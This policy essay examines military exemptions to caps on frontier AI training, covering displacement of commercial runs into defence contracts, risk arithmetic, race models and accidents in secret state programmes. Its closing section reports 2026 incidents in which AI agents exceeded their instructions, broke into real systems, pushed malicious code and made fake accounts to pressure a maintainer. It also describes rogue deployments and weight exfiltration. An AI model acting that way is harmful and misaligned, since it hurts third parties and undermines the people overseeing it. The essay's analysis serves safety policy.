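In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a general account of when a technology's mix of military and civilian uses prevents arms control. Almost every technology has both kinds of use, they argue, so dual use alone can't explain why states limit some weapons and not others. In their account, the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish the military uses from the civilian ones, and how closely the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and its civilian economy.

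If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is highly integrated, close inspection also reveals things such as unrelated weapons or industrial secrets. States can often cope with one of these difficulties, but agreement is least likely when both are present, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating tends to reveal more than governments will accept.

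Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But enrichment takes place in a few specialised plants, and an inspector can enter one without learning much about the rest of the country's armed forces or industry.

Military and civilian training of frontier models are hard to tell apart. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI as unusually small. During pretraining there may be no gap, because a general-purpose model for an army learns from largely the same text as one for office workers. Later in training, classified data and lower refusal rates provide some evidence of a military purpose, but only to someone who can examine the data or the model.

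Training AI models is less integrated into military work than using them is. Armed forces already use the models widely. More than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had tried the department's AI tools by May 2026, and in August ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Most training still happens in companies' data centres, where an inspector might learn commercial secrets but little about military operations. Training on classified data would change this, and an exemption would encourage the change by rewarding companies for moving their largest training runs into secure facilities.

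A cap on all training, military and civilian, would avoid the first difficulty by applying one limit whatever the purpose, as the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions did. The difficulty of integration would remain, since inspectors would have to check military sites as well as companies.

### How a forbidden run becomes defence work

Companies could begin to move civilian training under a military exemption by changing only the paperwork. A company might be preparing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for its next commercial model when a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP takes effect, with an exemption for defence work. It can abandon the run or find a defence customer. A defence ministry that wants the best model it can get could then sign a contract with the company to develop a "national security model", using the same training text and code.

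The contract need not be large. If the chips run at 40 percent of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours and would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is less than the ceiling of each contract the Pentagon awarded in July 2025, though staff and experiments would cost extra. The company might offer a discount, because it would learn how to train larger models while its competitors could not.

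The company then assigns the same engineers to the run. Some may already have clearances, as OpenAI's do. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. The company can close off part of its data centre for the exempt run and use the same chips for civilian customers after the run ends.

When training ends, the ministry receives its model, and the company can also sell civilian customers access to it if the exemption allows. If the exemption forbids such sales, the company can still use the large model to write training text and grade answers for a smaller commercial model that stays under the limit. This technique, called distillation, could make the smaller model better than any the company could have trained within the limit without the large one. The company could also offer the large model to weapons manufacturers, power companies and banks,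 which can all claim some importance to national security.

Competitors would seek their own defence contracts to keep up. The effect on the overall danger would depend partly on how many training runs moved under the exemption.

Nobody has observed this kind of displacement, because no cap exists. But companies already have the contracts, cleared engineers and adapted models, so the only new step would be to reclassify the large training run itself. Some companies might refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weak evidence that they would refuse, since the company objected to two uses of its models and was willing to support most other military work.

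### Ownership, purpose or later use?

Drafters could try to prevent displacement by exempting only training on government-owned computers. Inspectors could check ownership against purchase records, and the exemption would not currently cover most large clusters. But a training run involves more than chips, and under the Pentagon's plan for classified data, the government would own the data while a company supplied the model and the engineers. A ministry could also take formal control of a company's chips and keep the same staff, as it could under an exemption based on who does the training.

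State ownership would also mean different things in different countries. China Telecom, a state-owned company, trains language models for ordinary customers. If it counted as part of the government, the exemption would cover commercial training. If it did not, the Chinese government could still direct it in ways that the US government could not direct Google.

A purpose test would exempt a training run if its purpose was military, regardless of who owned the chips. This test fails because a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and even the word "exclusively" in the EU's exemption depends on what the parties say they intend.

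The phrase "all lawful purposes" in the Pentagon's contracts has a related weakness. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the rules on autonomous weapons are mostly the department's own policies, so the department can change what counts as lawful. OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, but critics doubt that a court would agree. Under a cap on training, a ministry that could redefine "defence" could similarly change what the exemption covers. The supplier could not be relied on to report a change of purpose, because it might not know of one. According to the California court, Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

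Later use is easier to observe. If a company sold an exempt model to civilians, the training run would count as a violation. Customers and competitors could often report such sales, and the threat of a penalty would make displacement less profitable. But regulators could apply this test only after the model had been trained. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports that Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi raises the same objection to EU law. He argues that by the time a military system enters the civilian market, regulators can't fully examine how its developer trained it.

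The delay matters most if the cap is meant to prevent loss of control, which could begin during training. The test is more useful if the cap is meant to prevent misuse, because it can keep a powerful model away from the public. The test would have to cover distilled models too, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a small model had learned from a large one.

Drafters could require an exempt run to pass all three tests: it takes place on government computers, it has an exclusively military purpose, and no civilian can use the model or anything trained on its output. This would remove most of a company's commercial reason to move its training into an exempt programme, but it would not stop an army from building its own programme.

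### Could an exempt programme survive without civilian customers?

Displacement depends on the companies staying strong enough to be useful contractors, and a cap might weaken them. Ministries get good models cheaply because civilian customers and investors pay for most of the research. If a cap stopped companies from selling ever larger models, investors might leave and research teams might shrink. The exempt programme would then have to pay for research that it used to get almost free.

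Governments have not shown that they can do this work well on their own. One US official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official was mainly describing a lack of tools, such as the ability to build AI agents, rather than weaker models. Still, a department that has trouble connecting a model to its email might also find it hard to train a better model.

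Frontier training could also become too expensive for a ministry. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that only the richest companies and states could afford it if costs kept rising. He thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of it went into the final runs of released models. A ministry that paid for one large run but not for the experiments behind it would soon fall behind.

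For the United States, however, $5 billion is about half a percent of a defence budget close to $1 trillion. Britain and France each spend less than a tenth as much on defence, so the argument applies better to them. American companies would also keep much of their income, because they could sell existing models and train new ones up to the limit. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a cap at that level would have left much of its business intact, though a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably hurt more.

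An exempt programme also only has to exceed the limit to defeat a cap, even if it moves more slowly than today's companies. That would be easiest soon after the cap took effect, when companies had spare chips and engineers were looking for work. Later the ministry would need new chips and new methods, with fewer civilian customers to help pay for them. Losing commercial support would therefore probably slow an exempt programme over the years, but would do little to prevent its first training runs above the limit.

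The Chinese army would face a similar problem if it kept relying on civilian models such as DeepSeek's, because a cap would prevent larger successors. To get larger models, it would have to pay for its own pretraining or ask a state-owned company to do it. China's shortage of advanced chips might constrain such a programme more than the loss of commercial revenue would.

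## How does an exemption change the danger that a cap is meant to reduce?

An exempt military model could escape its operators just as a company's model could, but terrorists and criminals would find it much harder to reach. An exemption can therefore weaken a cap meant to prevent loss of control more than one meant to prevent misuse. This argument also assumes that forbidden training would move into exempt programmes or that all large runs share the same flaw. Otherwise, a cap that exempted two training runs out of ten would keep most of its value against loss of control, because it would still stop the other eight.

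### Ownership and access

Loss of control arises from building and running a system, so a decision never to release it doesn't remove the danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains that an AI agent pursuing unintended goals could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters while only its developer's staff were using it, and possibly even during training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise treats loss of control as a core threat from internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of its models.

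Developers may also give a model more freedom when they use it internally than when customers use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) considers systems that can call on other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and start training runs that alter later models. No single check, such as a filter or periodic audit, covers the combined risk. A defence laboratory that used its model to help build the next one would face the same problem.

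Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The same month, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that harm may come from capable agents used in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models.

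The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Malicious use requires a person with harmful intentions and access to the model, and a ministry can limit access to staff with security clearances. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium to keep them from rogue actors, and a military exemption is compatible with that aim.

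The distinction isn't absolute. METR also warns that a developer's own employees might misuse a model and that outsiders might steal it. And restricting access gives some protection against loss of control, because a model on an isolated network has fewer ways to escape. How much it helps depends on the model's abilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a system far more intelligent than people could persuade them to leave it running.

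If each large training run carries some chance of catastrophe, fewer runs are better than more, even when armies conduct the remaining ones. Opponents of exemptions can argue that if models above the cap are safe to build, companies should be allowed to build them too, and that if nobody knows how to keep such models under control, a defence ministry doesn't know either. This argument treats danger as all or nothing, so it leaves out the benefit of reducing the number of runs.

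### Ten training runs a year

Suppose that without a cap, developers would carry out ten training runs a year above the proposed limit, eight civilian and two military. Each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through loss of control, and smaller runs carry no such risk. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

If each training run independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For ten runs a year, that is 9.6 percent. A cap with a military exemption that leaves two runs a year lowers the risk to 2.0 percent, a reduction of almost four fifths. A full-coverage cap that everyone obeyed would bring it to zero, but a government that couldn't obtain one would have good reason to accept the weaker cap.

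The cap reduces the danger less if it displaces civilian runs into military programmes. If six of the eight civilian runs continue under defence contracts, eight runs remain, including the two that were already military. The yearly risk is then 7.7 percent, and the cap removes only about a fifth of the danger. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 percent with no cap, 55 percent with this displacement, and 18 percent if only the two original military runs remained.

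An exemption can also defeat the cap if all the training runs share a technical flaw. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the training method everyone uses is unsafe, and that any large run with an unsafe method ends in catastrophe. The risk is then 10 percent whether there are two large runs or ten, so limiting only civilian runs does not change it. Only a cap that also stopped the military runs would reduce the risk.

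A shared flaw need not be fatal every time, however. The table varies how often an unsafe method leads to catastrophe.

| Assumption about the danger | No cap (10 runs) | Exemption (2 runs) | Exemption with displacement (8 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% risk in each run | 9.6% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 10% chance of an unsafe method, which always causes catastrophe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% chance of an unsafe method, which causes catastrophe in half of runs | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
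| 10% chance of an unsafe method, which causes catastrophe in a tenth of runs | 6.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% |

In the last row, as in the first, each run has an average risk of 1 percent. The civilian limit still removes most of the danger, even though all developers share the flaw. A shared flaw makes the limit worthless only if the flaw is almost certain to cause a catastrophe whenever somebody uses the method at that scale.

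Models trained under an exemption are likely to share the flaws of commercial models. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Rendall and colleagues write that reinforcement learning rewards a model for what it does while leaving its reasons largely unknown. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. None of these problems depends on who owns the computers, and an exempt programme staffed by a company's engineers would probably inherit the company's methods.

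Other failures, such as a badly configured network or an operator who ignores a warning, would be more independent. The AISI tests offer a little evidence for both views. Models from two competing developers took unsanctioned actions, but one model accounted for nearly all of them. So developers who share a general method may still produce models that differ considerably in how dangerous they are.

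How strongly someone should object to a military exemption depends on how hard they think it is to control a superintelligent system. If they think almost any such system built with current methods would escape, they will see little value in a cap that leaves two programmes running. If they think careful developers usually succeed, they will value the reduction from ten runs to two and worry mainly about displacement.

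### Five attempts a year

For misuse, suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 million people can use a company's frontier model and that they make five serious attempts a year to cause mass harm with it, or one for every 100 million users. A cap then stops the company from training the model, but an exempt programme trains a similar one for 50,000 cleared users. At the same rate, those users would make 0.0005 attempts a year, or one every 2,000 years.

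Cleared users may not behave like the public. Vetting should exclude some dangerous people, but those who pass may be more skilled and use a model with fewer filters. Even if each were 100 times as likely as an ordinary user to attempt something serious, together they would make only one attempt every 20 years.

A leak would matter much more. If there is a 5 percent chance that the exempt model leaks to all 500 million people, this adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 expected attempts a year. The total is then just over 0.25, compared with 5 without a cap, so the cap still prevents about 95 percent of expected attempts.

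That figure covers one year, but a government can't recall a leaked model. METR notes that the risk of theft remains for as long as the developer keeps the weights, even if all training and use have stopped. If each year brings a new 5 percent chance of a first leak, and a leaked model attracts five attempts a year from then on, the expected total over ten years is about 12 attempts, compared with 50 without the cap. The cap still prevents about three quarters of the attempts, although those made with a leaked model may be harder to stop. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when anyone can download a model's weights.

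Displacement weakens a cap against misuse less than it weakens a cap against loss of control. If displacement turned one exempt model into four, each with a 5 percent chance of leaking in the first year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 19 percent. The expected number of attempts at misuse would be about 0.9, so the cap would still prevent roughly four fifths of the five attempts expected without it. But if the exemption let contractors sell access to civilians, the public would have the model again and all five attempts could return. Most of the cap's protection against misuse therefore depends on banning civilian access to exempt models.

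The calculation leaves out misuse by the state that owns the model. A government might use a military model to attack another country's power grid or suppress its own citizens, and security clearances wouldn't prevent that, because the users would be following orders. Restricting access is a much weaker defence if the cap is also meant to prevent such abuse, and it is also weaker if a few trained insiders could do as much harm as thousands of ordinary users.

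### What happens if exempt programmes race?

Both examples assume that the risk from each run or user is fixed. In practice, a laboratory that fears losing to a rival may test less and train sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success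 as being as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But lower safety also raises the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

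Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows every team's capability. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teams, enmity 1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
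| Ten teams, enmity 0.2 | 50% | 68% | 58% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

The percentages are high partly because a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster in this model, so only the comparisons are useful. Cutting the number of teams from ten to two lowers the danger at either level of enmity. A cap with an exemption might do this by taking companies out of the race. But the remaining teams would be rival armed forces, which may be more hostile to each other than companies are. If enmity rose from 0.2 to 1 as the number of teams fell from ten to two, *en* would stay at 2 and the risk in the first column would stay at 50 percent. The risk would fall from 68 to 67 percent in the second column and rise from 58 to 67 percent in the third.

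Adding teams can slightly reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than haste. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. Secret military programmes would not get the full benefit, since each would know something about its own capability. Hiding capabilities can still reduce the risk between bitter rivals. With two teams, enmity of 1 and *μ* = 3, the risk is 15 percent if each knows only its own capability and 30 percent if both capabilities are public. When enmity and *μ* are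 both low, as in the bottom row of the table, openness is safer than secrecy.

This could support secrecy for military laboratories, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Their model also doesn't let teams agree to stop. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also allows for hidden progress, assuming that others see a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. It also assumes that those capabilities create no risk during that lag, which fits misuse of a public model better than it fits a military system that might escape during training.

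Gan models three AI laboratories racing through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hoped to gain, but each laboratory counts only its own share of that loss when choosing its speed. Each also wants to profit from finishing first. In his main scenario, the laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computation they put into research would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1 percent. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit may be lost.

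A cap with an exemption resembles this partial restraint because it binds some developers and leaves others free to race. The comparison is imperfect because Gan's restrained laboratory stays in the race, while companies under a training cap would drop out of it, at least for models above the limit. His laboratories also compete for customers. Two armed forces might value winning more than companies do, or might fear a catastrophe more, and we can't tell which from the model.

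Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their discoveries at once, since none could then get ahead. This is compatible with the earlier result about ignorance, because learning that a rival is close can make a laboratory hurry, but having all of the rival's methods removes the reason to. An exempt programme would do the opposite of publishing and keep its methods secret to preserve its lead.

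### Would fewer developers be more careful?

Defenders of an exemption can argue that a few government programmes would face less competitive pressure than a crowded industry. The best theoretical support for this argument is *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the resulting AI is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway.

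Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make development safer, because the firm can work on both speed and safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes combining fewer competitors with more support for each. It also reports that a government project designed to put safety first could improve the outcome and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Two well-funded exempt programmes might fit this description better than ten companies short of money and chips.

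The reply depends on the purpose of those programmes. A laboratory that a defence ministry builds to win a military race does not put safety first. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to ask for AI that serves their own interests, and expect those that don't put power first to lose influence to those that do. Displacement would also undo the advantage of having fewer developers, because companies would reappear as contractors. Drafters who rely on this reply should therefore limit both the number of exempt runs or programmes and who may own them.

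There would almost certainly be at least two exempt programmes, since neither the United States nor China would leave the other with the only one. Armstrong and colleagues' model still gives a high risk for two hostile teams. An exemption would leave fewer developers racing above the limit than having no cap, but a full-coverage cap would leave none. Fewer developers is therefore a reason to accept an exemption only if governments can't agree on full coverage or can't make it work.

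### Would a civilian cap delay everyone?

Even if military programmes would eventually build the dangerous model, a cap on companies might delay those programmes by shrinking the civilian research and investment they rely on. Researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control such models, and governments could use it to extend the cap.

How long the delay would last is uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. These figures concern countries outside an agreement. Exempt programmes inside the two leading countries could end the delay sooner, because they would start with the best chips and methods.

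Losing computation also slows a programme less than proportionally. In Gan's model, installed computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computation used for research only doubles the pace of research at a given level of ability. Halving the share of computation that goes into research therefore delays the end of the period from 18 months to 22.1 months. By the same formula, cutting the share to one tenth would delay it to about 33 months. If a civilian cap halved an exempt programme's computation but did not stop its growth, the delay would be about four months.

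A delay of a few months could still be valuable. At full racing speed in Gan's main scenario, one extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Longer delays would help more, because a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

These benefits come largely from Gan's assumptions. He sets the rate of safety progress so that a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, a target he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His results therefore aren't evidence that a year's delay would help that much. In his framework, slowing down could even increase the risk if keeping an AI model longer creates more danger than safety research removes.

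A civilian cap might also make safety research less productive. Outside researchers would have no lawful models above the limit to study, while staff of exempt programmes would have such models but might not publish what they learned. Those staff could read civilian work on smaller models, but it would help them only if the findings also applied to larger ones. The case for delay would be stronger if exempt programmes had to share safety findings, and stronger still if the exemption were only partial and they had to wait until civilian researchers had solved particular problems.

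### When the cap is meant to prevent military dominance

If a cap is meant to stop one state from gaining a decisive advantage, an exemption for military programmes directly defeats its purpose, because those programmes are its main target. Keeping their models away from the public doesn't reduce this danger, because rivals fear the state's own use of them.

Experts disagree about how large such an advantage could be. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligent AI, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. But Rendall and colleagues add that states might act quickly in a crisis out of fear of a first strike, even if the fear was unjustified. An exemption could make that fear worse. Today rivals can get a rough idea of what a country's laboratories can do from its public models. If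 companies had to stop at the cap while secret programmes continued, rivals would learn much less from those models, and a government worried about falling behind would have to guess what the secret programmes could do.

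## Are secret state programmes safer or more dangerous than commercial ones?

A defence laboratory can probably guard a model against thieves and criminals better than a company can. There is much less reason to expect it to have fewer accidents, and secrecy makes its record hard to check. But state programmes would have to be far more dangerous than companies to cancel the benefit of a cap that exempts them. In the earlier example of ten training runs a year, each of the two exempt runs would have to be about five times as risky as a company's run. We can't estimate that ratio from history, but we can learn from past cases how secret programmes fail.

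### What a state laboratory can do better

Governments' clearest advantage over companies is in preventing theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection for a model. The highest would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the report, no developer could yet reach that level, and reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Those agencies already run networks with no connection to the internet and investigate people before hiring them.

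Vetting seems to keep out most people who would abuse their access. In 2013 the inspector general of the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, told a senator of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. That is few for an agency with tens of thousands of employees, though it includes only the cases the agency detected.

A ministry also has no product launch deadline to meet. If a model did badly in safety tests, the ministry could keep it in the laboratory for another year without losing customers.

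How well these advantages prevent accidents depends on what causes the accidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents would need the means, a motive, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to stop it.

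An isolated military network would reduce the opportunity but not the motive, which comes from training. An exempt programme would also increase the means, because its purpose would be to build more capable models.

Armed forces can run dangerous technology safely. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors since 1955 and says that none has ever had an accident or released radiation that harmed people. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, interviewed its officers and was known for strict training. The Soviet navy was more secretive and had a worse record. Eight sailors died within weeks of a reactor failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and a refuelling explosion killed ten men in 1985. The organisation's attitude to safety evidently mattered more than state ownership. Rickover's engineers also had a good theory of how reactors work, and nobody yet has one for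 large AI models.

### Deadlines, cyber operations and unchecked mistakes

A ministry without customers still has rivals to hurry it, and Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use is itself a deadline.

Military work also puts models in riskier settings. Companies usually train a model to refuse to break into other people's computers, and they add filters in case it tries. An offensive cyber unit needs a model that will break in, and it must eventually connect that model to real networks. Isolating the model in the laboratory no longer protects it once the unit is using it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, and by 2010 it had also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant.

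Secrecy leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Outside physicists might have missed the error too, but they had no chance to look. A secret laboratory that trained a model well above a cap would also be relying on a forecast of what the model could do, and few outsiders could question that forecast.

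### Anthrax, stolen hacking tools and nuclear near misses

In early April 1979 a secret Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, working in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that colleagues had told him workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machines without replacing it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

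The plant's managers could not tell the city's doctors the truth without exposing a breach of the convention. An exempt AI programme would be legal and have less to hide, so Sverdlovsk is a better guide to a state that secretly breaks a full-coverage cap. This is a difficulty for supporters of full coverage because, if inspection is weak, a complete ban may turn a declared military laboratory into a hidden one, whose staff would find it harder to ask for help after an accident.

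According to the FBI, the anthrax mailed to news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001 came from a legal, defensive programme. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a researcher there, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

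If the FBI was right, vetting failed to stop a skilled employee who acted alone. A military AI programme could watch its staff more closely than a biology laboratory can, because a computer can record every request to a model, while a missing trace of powder is hard to notice. But somebody has to read those records, and people who work on secret attacks may have legitimate reasons for requests that would look alarming elsewhere.

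The WannaCry attack is the case most directly comparable to AI, because it used software that had escaped from a secret state programme. The NSA had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and written a tool, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. The next month, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool.

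The CIA lost a large collection of hacking tools at about the same time, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017. An internal CIA review found that the unit concerned had prioritised building cyber weapons over securing its own systems, and that the agency might still not have known about the loss if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them. The reviewers estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so its size alone would not have protected it from such a theft.

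A stolen model would be less useful to an ordinary criminal than EternalBlue was, because running it takes expensive chips, but it would be harder to counter. Two months before WannaCry, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so patched computers were safe from that route of attack. Nobody can issue a patch for a leaked model, although defenders with equally capable models could use them to find and repair their own weaknesses.

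Given these thefts, the 5 percent yearly chance of a leak assumed in the earlier misuse example looks too low for an agency whose staff use a model in daily operations. It is more plausible for weights that never leave a few guarded machines.

Nuclear weapons have the longest record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear history to test two theories. One is that organisations can handle hazardous technology with almost no serious errors if leaders put safety first, build in backups and train staff constantly. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to correct a mistake.

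One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots who believed that war had begun headed for interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

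Sagan found that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Backup systems sometimes created new ways to fail, and loyalty and secrecy discouraged military units from reporting problems and learning from them. Yet no American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, even though the Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. That record is the best historical argument for trusting state programmes.

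The comparison with nuclear weapons only partly applies to AI. Engineers understood what would set off a warhead and could fit physical safeguards against it, and a warhead in storage does nothing. An AI agent acts continuously, and its developers can't list in advance everything that might lead it to act badly. The organisational problems carry over better, because an officer whose career depends on a secret project has the same reasons to keep quiet about a near miss with an AI model as about one with a bomber.

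These cases don't show that secret programmes are more dangerous than commercial ones. Programmes that ran safely attract little attention, and some accidents may still be secret. Companies have also had accidents, such as the 1984 gas leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

### AI agents that got out in 2026

Four containment failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

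Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them on July 30. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It therefore learned of the January incident about seven months late, through its preparations for an outside review.

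In the July incident at AISI, the testers had given the agents internet access on purpose, so there was no configuration error. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). AISI has since tightened its security and monitoring.

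To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

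Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A defence ministry might do better on security, but it would have no obvious advantage in correcting the models. Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that it couldn't avoid the models' faults by changing supplier.

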